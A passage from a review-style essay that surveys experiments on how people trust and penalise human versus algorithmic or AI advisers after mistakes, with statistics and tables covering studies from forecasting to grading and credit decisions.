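Bogert and colleagues measured the weight on advice with the same absolute-value formula as the river experiment by Leffrang, Bösch and Müller. Participants gave bad advice 0.11 less weight than good advice when it came from the crowd, and over 0.14 less when it came from the algorithm. The algorithm thus lost 0.035 more weight than the crowd (95 per cent confidence interval 0.001 to 0.068, p = 0.043), though it had started with more.

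In the procedure described, participants never learned the true count, so they could judge the advice only against the photograph and their own guess. The result therefore shows how people respond to advice that looks wrong, rather than how far they trust an adviser after learning that it was wrong. The regression coefficients fit this reading, since they imply that participants discounted bad advice on easy photographs but hardly at all on hard ones. An estimate of 30 looks clearly wrong for a photograph of 15 people, but few people could tell a crowd of 2,000 from one of 4,000.

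The crowd also differs from an ordinary human adviser. An error in an average of 5,000 guesses isn't one person's lapse, and people may think a crowd is unlikely to be wildly wrong. A manager might respond differently to a single planner who mistakenly doubled the number of occupied beds.

Leffrang and colleagues revealed the true answer after every forecast. Their 87 participants decided how high to stack sandbags beside a river and lost money for every centimetre of error. In the first round, anyone who followed the advice lost 30 per cent of their starting tokens. The weight participants gave the advice immediately afterwards changed by almost the same amount whether the adviser was labelled human or machine. When the researchers also controlled for what participants had expected of their adviser, the estimated difference changed from 0.007 to −0.076 and was just as imprecise.

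The experiment had little chance of finding a moderate penalty gap, so its result is compatible with the gap of 0.035 in the photograph experiment. The true gap would have to be about 0.38, more than the average weight on advice, to give the experiment an 80 per cent chance of detecting it at the usual 5 per cent threshold. Detecting a gap as small as 0.035 with the same design would require roughly 10,000 participants.

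The timing of the error is also a problem, because participants chose their first-round weight for the bad forecast itself, while looking at a chart of earlier water levels. Anyone who thought the forecast looked wrong would already have given it less weight, and so would have had less trust to lose when the true level appeared.

The word "expert" may also matter. The human in the 2015 studies was an amateur forecaster. Leffrang and colleagues note that earlier research associates human expertise with stronger aversion to algorithms, so the label should have made it easier to find a larger penalty for the machine. But people may also expect more of an expert and react more strongly to an expert's mistake. If so, the label could have raised the human's penalty to match the algorithm's. An experiment would need a third group, advised by an ordinary person, to separate the effect of being human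 from that of being an expert.

Before the first round, participants expected about as much from the algorithm as from the expert. They also saw the past average error, which gave them a reason not to expect perfection. If people penalize machines more heavily in other experiments because their expectations are unrealistic, this experiment removed much of that cause.

### A financial adviser's mistake

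Han and Ko (2025), in *Trust Formation, Error Impact, and Repair in Human–AI Financial Advisory*, measured trust before and after an error in a larger sample. They recruited South Korean adults who had invested in funds. In their first study, 189 people read identical recommendations from either certified experts with over ten years' experience or an AI "robo-advisor". At this baseline, when nobody had seen an error, participants trusted the AI more (4.79 against 4.44 on a seven-point scale) and were more willing to keep relying on it (4.63 against 4.12, also out of seven).

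The second study followed 294 people through three rounds of advice from a human or an AI. Everyone received accurate advice in the first round. In the second, about a third received accurate advice again, while the others learned that the recommended fund had lost money. Some of those who saw the loss then read an explanation of its causes, such as a decline in the biotechnology sector. After each round, participants rated their trust, satisfaction and intention to keep relying on the adviser.

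The error clearly reduced trust. Han and Ko report that it explained 14.1 per cent of the variation in how trust changed that remained after accounting for the other factors in the analysis (partial eta squared = 0.141). The error's effect on trust did not differ significantly between the human and the AI (partial eta squared = 0.006), nor did its effects on satisfaction and intended reliance. Han and Ko conclude that trust in AI differs from trust between people and is especially sensitive to errors, but their comparison of the two advisers doesn't support that conclusion.

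This test covers all three rounds, so it could miss a brief difference immediately after the error. It also concerns stated trust in an imaginary investment, in which participants risked no money of their own. But unlike the 2015 studies, this study measured the same people before the error and had both advisers make the same error.

### Regaining trust after good advice

Leffrang and colleagues found a difference between the two labels only later in the experiment. From the second round to the tenth, the weight participants gave the algorithm's advice rose by 0.28 more than the weight they gave the expert's (standard error 0.15), a difference significant only at the 10 per cent level. After controlling for participants' initial expectations, the difference was 0.32 and significant at the 5 per cent level. The data are compatible with a difference in recovery anywhere from almost nothing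 to about 0.6.

One possible explanation is that once people had seen the algorithm perform well, they treated its first forecast as an outlier. Leffrang and colleagues also suggest that participants began with doubts about the algorithm, which good forecasts then removed. No group received good advice from the start, so the experiment can't show whether people were recovering from the error or would have placed more and more weight on an accurate algorithm anyway.

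Han and Ko's second study shows why it is useful to include a group that sees no error. Participants who saw the error and read an explanation trusted their adviser more in the third round than in the first (4.75 against 4.50). Trust also rose among those who saw the error without an explanation (from 4.55 to 4.73, only marginally significant) and among those who saw no error (from 4.60 to 4.88). Most of the apparent improvement after the error must therefore have another source, such as growing familiarity with the task. Without the no-error group, the results might have suggested that an adviser could gain trust by making a mistake and then explaining it.

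Trust recovered more from the second round to the third among people who read an explanation, and this effect did not differ significantly between the human and the AI. The effect on intended reliance did differ significantly (p < 0.05), but this was the only significant result among three related measures, and the test doesn't show which adviser benefited more from giving an explanation.

### When people react in opposite directions

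Even if people penalise human and machine advisers equally on average, some may penalise machines more and others humans more, so that the differences cancel out. Fenneman, Sickmann and colleagues (2021), in *Two distinct and separable processes underlie individual differences in algorithm adherence*, looked for such differences among 103 people who invested with human and algorithmic fund managers.

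Each participant played four games of 24 rounds, two with a human manager and two with an algorithm. In every round they forecast the fund's return, decided whether to invest and then saw the result. The researchers took the human managers' returns from real people in an earlier experiment and constructed almost identical returns for the algorithms, so participants could compare the two kinds of manager on similar performance. However, a poor return could come from bad luck as well as bad judgement.

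On average, participants invested in a larger share of rounds with algorithms than with humans, though the difference of 0.95 percentage points was not significant. But individuals varied widely. Forty-five people invested more often with humans, 46 more often with algorithms, and 12 equally often with both.

Fenneman and colleagues then examined how people changed their forecasts after a disappointing return. Participants who generally avoided the algorithms gave more weight to an algorithm's disappointing results, while those who favoured the algorithms gave such results less. The researchers found no such pattern when returns were better than expected.

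The difference was statistically significant (p < 0.001) but small. On a forecasting scale from −6 to +6 per cent, a participant whose preference leaned towards humans by one standard deviation lowered the forecast for an algorithm by about 0.07 percentage points more than the forecast for a human. It is also unclear which caused which, because the researchers measured both the preference and the forecasts in the same games. A dislike of algorithms could make people react more strongly when algorithms fail, or a strong reaction to failure could make people avoid algorithms.

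Participants' forecasts of the return only partly explained their decisions. The researchers also estimated the expected return at which each person was equally likely to invest or not. Some people required a higher expected return from an algorithm than from a human. This difference in thresholds explained about 47 per cent of the variation in how much people favoured algorithms, while differences in forecasts explained about 18 per cent. The two were unrelated, so a person may expect the same performance from both managers, even after an error, and still require more from the algorithm before investing.

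The type of manager people met first also affected their preference. People who began with an algorithm invested with algorithms in 6.9 percentage points more rounds than with humans, while people who began with a human invested with algorithms in 3.3 points fewer. An experimenter who always showed the human first could therefore create an initial preference for humans and later mistake it for a reaction to the algorithm's errors.

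### Advisers that argue for their answers

An adviser that gives only numbers cannot defend them, but a chatbot can explain its answers and respond to objections, so people may keep relying on it despite a poor record. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) tested this with two-choice questions on physics, logic and probability. Participants first answered alone and then discussed five of the questions with an adviser. The first four conversations established the adviser's record. The fifth tested reliance, measured by how often participants adopted the adviser's answer when it differed from their own.

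The first three experiments used only language models as advisers, so they do not compare models with humans, but they show that people need feedback before they penalise errors. In the third experiment, the final question was one the participant had answered correctly and with great confidence, and the model always argued for the wrong answer. When participants learned the correct answer after each conversation, 67 per cent followed a model that had been right four times, and 21 per cent followed one that had been wrong four times. Without feedback, the figures were 38 and 48 per cent, not a significant difference.

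Even with feedback, some people kept following a model with a consistently bad record. In the first experiment, which ended with a question participants felt unsure about, 61 per cent still accepted the model's answer after four errors. A good argument can persuade people even when they have reason to distrust its source.

The fourth experiment compared GPT-5 with human advisers, who were other participants. Each adviser argued for the correct answer in all four early conversations or in only two, and all 263 decision-makers received feedback.

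| Adviser | First conversation | Last conversation, four out of four right | Last conversation, two out of four right |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 74% | 90% | 55% |
| Human | 50% | 51% | 45% |

The figures show how often people adopted the adviser's answer. The first column comes from the group whose adviser was right half the time, a baseline that Jones and colleagues chose after seeing that their planned one contained too many correct answers. Adoption differed between a perfect record and a mixed one by 35 percentage points for GPT-5 and 6 for the human, and these two effects were significantly different (p = 0.002). With the mixed record, adoption was 19 points lower than in the first conversation for GPT-5 and 5 points lower for the human. The penalty gap is therefore −14 points, meaning that the drop was larger for the machine.

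The human started with much less influence, however. Even after two right answers out of four, the rate expected from guessing on two-choice questions, participants still followed GPT-5 more often than the human. GPT-5 lost about a quarter of its starting influence and the human about a tenth, but these figures come from small groups, and the human's loss could easily be due to chance.

The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of believing that an adviser is human. The researchers called both the person and GPT-5 "an advisor". Nearly everyone who talked to GPT-5 recognised it as an AI, but 53 per cent of those who talked to a person also thought their adviser was an AI. Those who talked to a person followed the advice about half the time, whether they thought it came from a person or an AI. GPT-5's messages were also about four times as long as the human adviser's and used mathematics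 far more often.

Human advisers may have been unable to gain influence from a good record because some gave confused reasons for correct answers. A participant could learn that the adviser had been right without concluding that the adviser understood the question. After seeing a perfect record, participants thought that GPT-5 and the human had said incorrect things about equally often, but the good record raised only GPT-5's reliability rating. Jones and colleagues also suggest that people see language models as more predictable than humans and so treat their past performance as a better guide to the future. If so, the larger reaction to GPT-5's errors could be reasonable.

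### Baseline, penalty and recovery gaps

The table sorts the experiments by when the difference between human and machine advisers appeared. "None found" means the researchers detected no average difference, which does not show that the two were equal.

| Experiment | Human in the comparison | Baseline gap | Penalty gap | Recovery gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dietvorst and colleagues | Usually the participant | Model started higher | Model lost more confidence, despite smaller errors | Not measured |
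| Prahl and Van Swol | Human adviser | None found | Machine lost more | – |
| Bogert and colleagues | Crowd of 5,000 | Algorithm started higher | Algorithm lost 0.035 more weight, without feedback | Not measured |
| Fenneman and colleagues | Human fund manager | None found; depended on order | None found on average; individuals differed | Not measured |
| Leffrang and colleagues | "Human expert" | None found | None found; estimate very imprecise | Algorithm regained 0.28 to 0.32 more weight |
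| Han and Ko | Financial experts | AI started higher | None found in stated trust | None found in stated trust |
| Jones and colleagues, fourth experiment | Another participant | GPT-5 started higher | GPT-5 lost more | Not measured |

None of these experiments found that people, on average, penalised the human significantly more than the machine. Four found a larger loss of trust in the machine, but in three of those the machine also started with more trust. The same was true of the call-centre experiment by Berger and colleagues. The machine's larger absolute loss in these experiments may partly reflect its higher starting point. Study 3b of the 2015 series is the clearest example. The number of perfect forecasts people expected from the model fell by nearly twice as much as the number they expected from the human, but both fell by the same proportion.

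Higher initial trust can't fully explain why one adviser loses more trust than another after a mistake. Prahl and Van Swol found that people penalized the machine more heavily, even though they had no general preference between the human and the machine. Han and Ko found that people initially trusted the AI more, but detected no larger fall in that trust. Their participants rated an adviser after a hypothetical loss, whereas Prahl and Van Swol measured how far people used the advice. The results may differ because people don't always act on the trust they report.

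The evidence for a recovery gap rests mainly on the river experiment.

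## Experiments in which people judge a described or labelled mistake

Two advisers rarely make exactly the same mistakes in a real task, so researchers can invent a mistake instead. In a vignette experiment, participants read a short story about an error, and the researcher changes only the words that name who made it. In a labelling experiment, everyone sees the same faulty judgement, such as a wrong grade, but the label saying who made it differs between participants. In the hospital example, a researcher could describe the 20-point miss and a nurse who cancelled a holiday because of it, then tell half the readers that the planner made the error and the rest that the program did.

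In these experiments, the human's error and the machine's error match in size, direction and consequences. But participants who read a story usually have no next forecast to weigh, so they report how angry they feel, whom they blame or what the organisation should do. Most of the evidence therefore concerns stated trust rather than trust shown through behaviour. Most of these experiments also lack a group that saw no error, so a harsher reaction to one source may reflect a difference in how people viewed the two sources before the mistake.

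### Blaming the human, dropping the algorithm

Renier, Schmid Mast and Bekbergenova (2021), in *To err is human, not algorithmic*, recruited 880 people to read about John, who is short of money and applies for a job or a mortgage. He is well qualified, but the company or bank turns him down by mistake. Some participants read that a recruiter or loan officer was entirely at fault, and others that an algorithm was. All of them then rated their reactions on five-point scales. These are the averages for the 709 who passed checks on attention and memory.

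| Reaction | Human erred | Algorithm erred |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptance of the mistake | 2.81 | 2.59 |
| Negative emotions | 3.04 | 3.21 |
| Blame | 3.81 | 3.38 |
| Accountability | 3.85 | 3.23 |
| Forgiveness | 2.75 | 2.47 |
| Train the human, or improve the algorithm | 4.17 | 4.64 |
| Fire the human, or stop using the algorithm | 2.44 | 3.38 |
| Nothing can be done | 2.12 | 1.70 |
| Keep using the company | 2.83 | 2.80 |

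Every difference except the last is statistically significant. Participants blamed the human more but also forgave them more. They were slightly more upset by the algorithm's mistake (by about 0.2 standard deviations) and much more eager to get rid of the algorithm (by about 0.9).

However, a recruiter who is fired loses an income, so a participant who thought the recruiter and the program equally likely to err again could still want to keep the recruiter. It would be fairer to ask which of them should assess the next applicant. Renier and colleagues did ask how often the decision-maker made such mistakes, and the average guess was 31 per cent. But they did not compare the guesses for the human and the algorithm, so it is unclear whether people wanted to drop the algorithm because they expected more errors from it.

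Some participants also read that such algorithms usually perform as well as humans, or better, but they found the mistake about as acceptable as those who did not read this (p = 0.52). The researchers had predicted that people who expected more of the algorithm would be more disappointed by its error. Someone following Bayes' rule might instead be more lenient, because one error is weak evidence against a good record. The information may have made little impression, since about four in ten of the people who read about an algorithm failed the checks for this analysis. The difference between human and algorithm also did not depend much on how badly the mistake hurt John.

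### Identical predictions with biased errors

People can also judge a source more harshly after watching it work. Mok, Nanda and Anderson (2023), in *People Perceive Algorithmic Assessments as Less Fair and Trustworthy*, showed 179 people ten loan applicants, each with a prediction of how likely the applicant was to repay. The predictions supposedly came from a "credit analyst" or a "statistical model". Participants guessed whether each prediction was right, learned whether the applicant had repaid and then rated the prediction.

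In every group, four of the ten predictions were wrong, and all four were forecasts of default for people who repaid. These errors affected two men and two women in the unbiased version and four women in the biased version.

Participants rated the model's predictions as less accurate, less fair and harder to understand than the analyst's identical ones. The differences appeared after people saw just one wrong prediction and tended to grow when all the errors affected women. People judged a biased analyst about as favourably as an unbiased model.

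The lower rating for accuracy is the hardest to justify, because both sources were right six times out of ten and participants saw every outcome. Fairness can reasonably depend on more than outcomes, since an applicant can ask an analyst to explain or reconsider. The stronger reaction to bias may also be reasonable, because four errors against women look like a rule, and people may expect a model to keep applying that rule to everyone it assesses.

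Women also made up a larger share of those who judged the model (57 per cent) than of those who judged the analyst (35 per cent). If women react more strongly to errors against women, the raw ratings would exaggerate the extra penalty for the biased model.

### When a company suffers less from an algorithm's error

The participants in these two experiments judged the decision-maker or its decisions. In *When Algorithms Fail*, Srinivasan and Abi (2021) instead studied how a mistake affects people's view of the company behind it. Across ten experiments with 2,999 participants in total, people usually thought less of the company when a human had made the mistake than when an algorithm had.

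One of the ten included people who read about no error, so it allows an estimate of the penalty gap. Its 403 participants read about an investment company that relied on either employees or algorithms. Some read only that the company reduced its clients' risks, while others read that a financial manager or a financial algorithm had made a mistake that lost clients money. All the participants rated the company on a scale that went up to 7.

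| Source | No error | After an error | Lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 5.31 | 3.63 | 1.68 |
| Algorithm | 5.55 | 4.55 | 1.00 |

The company's penalty was 1.68 points for the human's error and 1.00 for the machine's, a gap of 0.68 points (p = 0.016). The small difference between the companies that had made no error was not significant. As in the call-centre experiment by Berger and colleagues, the "before" and "after" figures come from different people.

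People's behaviour followed the same pattern as their ratings. After a retailer launched a charity campaign with an offensive headline, participants could give the charity part of their 150-cent payment through the retailer. They gave an average of 21 cents if an algorithm had designed the advertisement and 8 cents if managers had. In another experiment, where the error affected the participants themselves, 177 students typed out a newspaper article, and the lab administrator then announced that the computer had lost their work. 64 per cent agreed to repeat the task when the administrator blamed an algorithm's error, compared with 42 per cent when the administrator blamed a human error.

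### Does a perceived mind explain it?

Srinivasan and Abi attribute these results to how much of a mind people think the source of an error has. They argue that people see an algorithm as less able than a human to form intentions and act on them, so people hold it less responsible and think less badly of the company.

In one experiment, 251 people read that either employees or an algorithm had caused a fault in Fiat Chrysler cars. Participants rated the employees higher than the algorithm for abilities such as planning, thinking and telling right from wrong (4.87 against 3.65 out of 7), and held them more responsible (5.11 against 4.53). They also rated the company lower when employees had caused the fault (4.17 against 4.59).

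The figures support only part of the explanation. The chain from perceived mind to responsibility to the company's rating accounts for 0.13 of the 0.42-point difference between the company's ratings. But among people who assigned equal responsibility, those who saw more of a mind behind the error rated the company higher. Multiplying the reported effects, 1.22 × 0.31, gives about 0.38 points in favour of the company whose employees had erred. This more than cancels the 0.13, so perceived mind on balance predicts a milder reaction to the human's error, and something else must explain why the reaction was harsher.

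Four further experiments varied how human the algorithm might seem. An algorithm could have a name, learn from data, make a subjective judgement or interact with customers. The figures are ratings of the company or, in the admissions experiment, of the university.

| Mistake | Version | Human erred | Algorithm erred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad investments | Algorithm without a name | 3.63 | 4.25 |
| | Algorithm called "Charles" | 3.63 | 3.74 |
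| Offensive posts on Twitter | Ordinary algorithm | 4.20 | 4.76 |
| | Machine-learning algorithm | 4.20 | 4.21 |
| Unfair university rejections | Objective error, in test scores | 3.99 | 4.46 |
| | Subjective error, in judging personality | 4.28 | 3.76 |
| Unsuitable clothes | Stylist chose alone | 3.37 | 3.82 |
| | Stylist chose with the customer | 3.48 | 3.41 |

The algorithm's advantage disappeared when it had a human name, learned from data or worked with the customer. For subjective judgements, the university suffered more from the algorithm's error than from a human's (p = 0.025).

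All four results fit the idea that people react to a human-like algorithm as they would to a human, but these experiments did not measure how much of a mind participants thought the algorithm had. Participants were not significantly more likely to call the source of the error human when the algorithm used machine learning. The reversal for subjective tasks also has a simpler explanation, which is that many people think algorithms are bad at judging personality and may blame a university for using one at all.

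Renier and colleagues found no comparable protection for the company, as their participants were equally willing to keep using it whether a person or an algorithm had rejected John. Hiring also calls for subjective judgement, which may explain the difference, but the result was much the same for mortgages. An algorithm's error may therefore not always do a company less harm than a person's.

### When the algorithm is the customary choice

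Human planners have long forecast demand for hospital beds, so a program that makes a mistake is often also new to the job. Tariq and colleagues separated the effect of being a machine from the effect of being new in two experiments with 1,199 people in the United States.

In the first, 594 participants read about a college that screened its applicants with either an admissions officer or an algorithm. The story presented one of these as the customary method: it had done the job for the past ten years, 85 per cent of the field used it, and the admissions system depended on it.

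A state commission then tested either the officer or the algorithm on 100 old applications. Thirty came from students who had never graduated, and the task was to pick them out. Whichever source took the test missed 16 of the 30. Participants read about a failure by either an officer or an algorithm, which was either the customary source or the new one. The untested source had no reported errors.

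The second experiment gave 605 people a similar story about a loudspeaker factory. The human or algorithm had to find 30 faulty speakers among 100 and missed 12.

Participants rated how serious the mistake was and how concerned they were about continued use of the source, and Tariq and colleagues averaged the two ratings. Participants also said whether the organisation should keep its usual method, and chose a human or an algorithm for the future. The researchers converted these last two answers into a measure of support for the source that had made the mistake.

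| Measure | Task | Humans customary, human erred | Humans customary, algorithm erred | Algorithms customary, human erred | Algorithms customary, algorithm erred |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seriousness and concern (1–6) | Admissions | 4.23 | 5.01 | 4.60 | 4.91 |
| | Loudspeakers | 4.68 | 5.36 | 4.93 | 5.16 |
| Support for keeping the source that erred (1–6) | Admissions | 3.62 | 1.86 | 2.48 | 3.03 |
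| | Loudspeakers | 3.54 | 1.59 | 1.88 | 2.77 |
| Recommended the source that erred | Admissions | 55% | 11% | 18% | 19% |
| | Loudspeakers | 48% | 6% | 7% | 31% |

When humans usually did the work, people were harsher on the algorithm by every measure. When algorithms usually did it, the difference in seriousness and concern was 60 per cent smaller for admissions and about two-thirds smaller for loudspeakers, but people still judged the algorithm's mistake more severely.

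Custom had a larger effect on what people wanted to do about the mistake. When algorithms were customary, people in both experiments showed more support for keeping an algorithm that had erred than a human who had. For admissions, the human's 45-point lead in recommendations disappeared, and for loudspeakers, a 42-point lead became a 23-point lead for the algorithm.

These comparisons set a customary source against a new one. When both sources were customary or both were new, participants still recommended the algorithm less often after a mistake. For admissions, 55 per cent recommended a customary human who had erred, and 19 per cent recommended a customary algorithm that had erred. When the source was new, the figures were 18 per cent for the human and 11 per cent for the algorithm. For loudspeakers, 48 per cent recommended the customary human and 31 per cent the customary algorithm, compared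 with 7 per cent for the new human and 6 per cent for the new algorithm.

Being human and being customary were therefore separate advantages. When humans are customary, as many participants in earlier studies probably assumed, the human has both advantages and the algorithm has neither. An experimenter who ignores custom may attribute the whole difference to a dislike of machines.

### Why custom might matter

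Tariq and colleagues call the effect "alternate aversion", a stronger dislike of whichever option is not the usual one. They connect it to the finding that people forgive harm from inaction more easily than harm from action. Keeping an organisation's old method can feel like doing nothing, while trying a new one is a choice that people can regret.

Favouring the customary source may also be rational. Ten years of service and wide adoption suggest an acceptable record, so a veteran adviser should lose less trust after one error than a newcomer. In the story, the system also depended on the customary method, so replacing it would be costly. A manager could expect the planner and the program to be equally accurate in future and still keep whichever one the hospital's other systems rely on.

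This may be why custom changed recommendations more than ratings of seriousness. Dropping a customary method could disrupt the whole organisation, whereas calling a mistake serious has no such effect. To separate the effect of expected accuracy from that of disruption, a researcher would need to give both sources the same record and make them equally easy to use.

The experiments also don't show how much support each source lost because of its error, since every participant read about a failed test before giving a recommendation. When the newcomer failed, low support for it partly reflected a wish to keep a customary method with no reported errors. The effect of custom could therefore arise because the customary method had more support to begin with, because it lost less support after an error, or both.

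What is customary may also vary by task. A manager who uses a chatbot every day to write letters may still see a program that forecasts bed numbers as new. In that case, general familiarity with AI wouldn't remove the disadvantage.

### Correcting a wrong grade

Participants in the vignette experiments knew about the mistake, but decision-makers often have to notice mistakes themselves. In *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) tested whether 1,339 Greek teachers would correct a wrong grade, and whether it mattered if the grade supposedly came from a colleague or an AI system.

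Each teacher saw a student's exercise with five answers, each marked correct or incorrect, and a suggested grade of 5 out of 10. Some teachers saw an exercise with four correct answers, which deserved an 8, so the suggestion was too harsh, while others saw one with a single correct answer, which deserved a 2, so it was too lenient. The teachers then gave their own grade, and the researchers measured how far it was from the fair grade.

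| Suggested grade | From a colleague | From an AI | Adjusted difference (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 points too harsh | 1.38 | 1.58 | 0.30 (0.10 to 0.50) |
| 3 points too lenient | 1.93 | 1.81 | −0.11 (−0.63 to 0.41) |

The first two columns of figures show the average error that remained in the teachers' own grades. When the suggestion was too harsh, more of the error remained if the suggestion came from an AI. The raw difference is 0.20 points, or 14 per cent. Goulas and colleagues report a difference of 22 per cent after adjusting for teachers' characteristics, subjects and counties. They found no significant difference for lenient suggestions, though the estimate is imprecise.

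To compare this with the weight on advice, we can treat the fair grade as the judgement a teacher would have made alone. With a harsh suggestion, the remaining error was then equivalent to a weight of 1.38/3 = 0.46 for the colleague and 1.58/3 = 0.53 for the AI, so the human's mistake influenced the teachers less than the machine's. The teachers graded only one exercise under each label and never received a second suggestion from the same source, so this result doesn't show that they lost trust in the human after a mistake. No group received a correct suggested grade, so we also can't tell whether the teachers would have followed the AI more closely in general.

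It isn't clear why only harsh grades produced the difference. Goulas and colleagues suggest that strictness can look like competence, and they attribute 73 per cent of the effect to the AI's higher perceived ability. But they also report that teachers rated the human's ability higher than the AI's for both harsh and lenient grades. If so, higher perceived ability can't explain why teachers left more of the AI's error in place. The teachers also gave these ratings after choosing a grade, and may have adjusted the ratings to fit that choice.

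General attitudes to AI don't explain the result either. On a scale from −5 to +5, teachers' average willingness to let an AI grade students was −1.03, and their average rating of its ethical acceptability was −1.33. People can disapprove of a machine doing a job and still leave its mistakes uncorrected. The task was also unusually easy, because teachers could work out the fair grade by counting the correct answers. Errors may be harder to spot in real coursework, and it is uncertain whether that would make teachers rely on an AI more or less.

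### Why blame, correction and future trust can diverge

Blame depends largely on whether someone could and should have acted differently, whereas trust in the next forecast depends on how likely another error is. Suppose the planner meant to write 65 per cent but typed 85 and didn't check it, while the program reached 85 because it counted patients who had already gone home. The manager can reasonably blame the planner for carelessness and not blame the program. But the planner probably won't make the same slip next week, while the program will keep counting absent patients until someone fixes it. The manager should therefore rely less on the program than on the planner, despite blaming it less. After a repair, the program may deserve more trust than it had before the error.

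Renier and colleagues' data fit this distinction. Across their participants, blame had a correlation of 0.70 with accountability but only 0.19 with wanting to fire the human or stop using the algorithm (0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one). The second correlation is weaker for the two groups combined than within each group, because participants blamed the human more but were less inclined to fire the human than to stop using the algorithm. Even so, blame alone would poorly predict whether people want to keep the human or the algorithm.

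Anger may also be a poor guide to how much trust an adviser loses. Renier and colleagues note that participants in Prahl and Van Swol's forecasting experiment reported similar emotions towards the human and the computer, although they penalised the computer more.

A machine's ability to learn can also affect blame and trust differently. People thought worse of Twitter when the algorithm that failed was one that learned from data. But in the call-centre experiment, people gave the software more weight when its errors shrank than when they stayed steady. If people think a machine can learn, they may hold it more responsible for an error and still expect it to do better next time.

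A manager who thinks highly of a program has less reason to check its forecast, so they may not notice a mistake and may leave more of it in the final plan. They also have more trust to lose once the true figure is known, as with GPT-5 in the chatbot experiment by Jones and colleagues. The hospital manager could therefore correct the program's forecast too little before Monday and reduce its weight too much afterwards.

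## Experiments that vary the size or kind of the error

Most experiments that compare human and machine mistakes use a single mistake and change only who made it, so the result could depend on which mistake the researchers chose. A "bigger" error can also mean at least four different things.

| What is bigger | Smaller error | Bigger error |
|---|---|---|
| Distance from the truth | Forecasting 70 per cent when 65 per cent of the beds fill | Forecasting 85 per cent |
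| Harm done | A 20-point overestimate leaves two nurses with little to do | The same overestimate leads the hospital to turn ambulances away |
| Obviousness | Failing to foresee a sudden outbreak of flu | Counting the beds on a ward that everyone knows is closed |
| Unlikeness to human error | Expecting a bad winter because the last one was bad | Doubling the forecast because someone renamed a ward |

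The further a forecast is from the truth, the more harm it tends to do and the odder it tends to look. But size, harm and oddness aren't equally good reasons to lose trust. A 20-point miss is the same evidence of inaccuracy whether it leaves two nurses idle or diverts ambulances, so a manager who is judging only an adviser's accuracy should ignore the harm.

### Distance from the truth

Dietvorst and Bharti (2020), in *People Reject Algorithms in Uncertain Decision Domains*, reported nine studies with 4,820 participants on how people react as forecasts get further from the truth. They found diminishing sensitivity to error, meaning that each extra unit of error bothers people less than the one before. In an example from Chicago Booth, the difference between a perfect forecast and one that is off by 2 feels larger than the difference between forecasts that are off by 10 and 12.

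In the formula penalty = error^α, with α between 0 and 1, each additional point of error adds less to the penalty than the one before. Dietvorst (2025) uses it in *Understanding People’s Preferences for Predictions* as an illustration, without claiming that people follow it exactly. If α is 0.5, the penalty is the square root of the error, so the first 2 points of error add 1.41 to the penalty, while going from 10 to 12 adds only 0.30.

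Someone with this penalty function can prefer the less accurate of two advisers. Suppose the planner is exactly right in four weeks out of ten and 20 points off in the other six, while the program is 10 points off every week.

| Measure | Planner | Program |
|---|---|---|
| Average error | 12 | 10 |
| Average squared error | 240 | 100 |
| Average square root of the error | 2.7 | 3.2 |

The program is better by the first two measures, but a manager whose reaction to an error is proportional to the error's square root will prefer the planner, as will a manager with any α below about 0.74.

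This manager would be equally unhappy with a 20-point miss from either source. People can therefore favour a human over a more accurate machine even when they penalise the same mistake equally, if they think the human is more likely to be exactly right. Dietvorst told Chicago Booth that human forecasters are "a little worse on average, but they could do anything".

The same mistake could still cost the program and the planner different amounts of trust if the manager expects the program's errors to repeat and the planner's to vary. After a 5-point miss, the manager would then rule out a perfect forecast from the program next time, but not from the planner.

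Dietvorst and Bharti tested how uncertainty affects these choices by giving people forecasting tasks that varied in predictability and letting them use either their own forecasts or an algorithm's. The algorithm always followed the best possible strategy, but its forecasts were perfect less often when the outcome was less predictable. People relied on themselves more as predictability fell, even when they recognised that the algorithm was better on average. As in most of the 2015 studies, participants were choosing between the algorithm and themselves, so their choices may partly reflect faith in their own judgement.

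The 2025 paper measures the reaction to each unit of error. About 250 people imagined predicting how many of a flower's five petals would have spots, and rated how happy they would be with each result on a nine-point scale. Being off by one petal rather than exactly right lowered the average rating by 2.30 points, and no further petal lowered it by more than 0.95. When the prediction was a bet on a die, the first unit of error lowered the rating by 5.25 points, and no later unit lowered it by more than 0.20. A bet on a single number pays nothing for a near miss, which may explain the sharper drop.

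Dietvorst also tested whether the pattern of a model's errors affects how many people use it. In one experiment, 501 people made 20 practice predictions of a number from three other numbers, and saw a model's prediction and the right answer each time. For half of the people the model was always off by 1, and for the rest it was exactly right half the time and off by 2 otherwise. Both models had the same average error and would earn their users the same expected bonus. When people chose between the model they had seen and their own prediction, 36 per cent chose the model if it was always off by 1, and 51 per cent did if it was sometimes exactly right. Their own predictions had been off by 1.77 on average, so most of those who rejected the model could expect to earn less.

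In another of the experiments, one model was always off by 1, while the other was perfect in two rounds out of ten and off by 4 or 8 in the rest. Of 504 people, 92 per cent chose the model that was always off by 1. A manager with the square-root penalty would also choose it, because its average penalty is 1, compared with 1.9 for the other model. Most people therefore care about the size of an error as well as whether there was one.

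Diminishing sensitivity and the Bayesian threshold can both hold, even though they seem to conflict, because they describe different reactions. Diminishing sensitivity was found in ratings of happiness with one prediction, which don't measure how far people would follow the next. Under the Bayesian threshold, a manager loses little trust after a small miss and a great deal after a large one. People may be nearly as unhappy with a 20-point miss as with a 40-point one and still conclude that only an incompetent forecaster could be off by 40.

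*People underestimate the errors made by algorithms for credit scoring* reports no sign of diminishing sensitivity in a representative survey. However, the survey questions were about how many errors an algorithm makes, not how far a single forecast is from the truth. In some cases, such as wrongly rejecting suitable job applicants, respondents would accept fewer errors from algorithms than from human experts. This suggests that people set a stricter standard for machines in advance, but it doesn't show how much trust they withdraw when either source makes a mistake.

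### Harm

Filiz, Judek and colleagues (2023), in *The extent of algorithm aversion in decision-making situations with varying gravity*, asked 143 students at a German university to imagine running a business that offers a service. Each student read about one of six services and chose whether an algorithm or human experts would provide it. The algorithm had a 70 per cent chance of success and the experts 60 per cent. The researchers drew a card from a pack with the stated odds to decide whether the service succeeded, and the student earned €4 if it did. Choosing the experts therefore reduced a student's expected earnings by 40 cents, whatever the service.

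Before choosing, students rated how serious the situation was, from 0 to 10.

| Service | Average seriousness | Chose the algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Reading MRI scans | 9.42 | 54% |
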